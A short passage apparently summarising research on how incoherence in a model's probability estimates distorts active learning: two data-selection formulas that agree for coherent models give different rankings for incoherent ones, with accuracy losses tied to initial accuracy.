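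Incoherence did more damage when a model had to choose which data to learn from. In one experiment, a simplified, incoherent model began with 25 data points and chose 100 more. Two standard formulas for judging which data would be most informative always give the same ranking for a coherent model, but they gave different rankings for this one. It learned less with one formula than it would have from data picked at random, but with the other it did almost as well as a fully coherent model.

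Eight other models also made different choices under the two formulas, on 26% to 80% of decisions. The more incoherent models tended to have more distorted judgments of which data would be informative. But how much accuracy a model lost by choosing differently depended on its initial accuracy, not on how incoherent it was.
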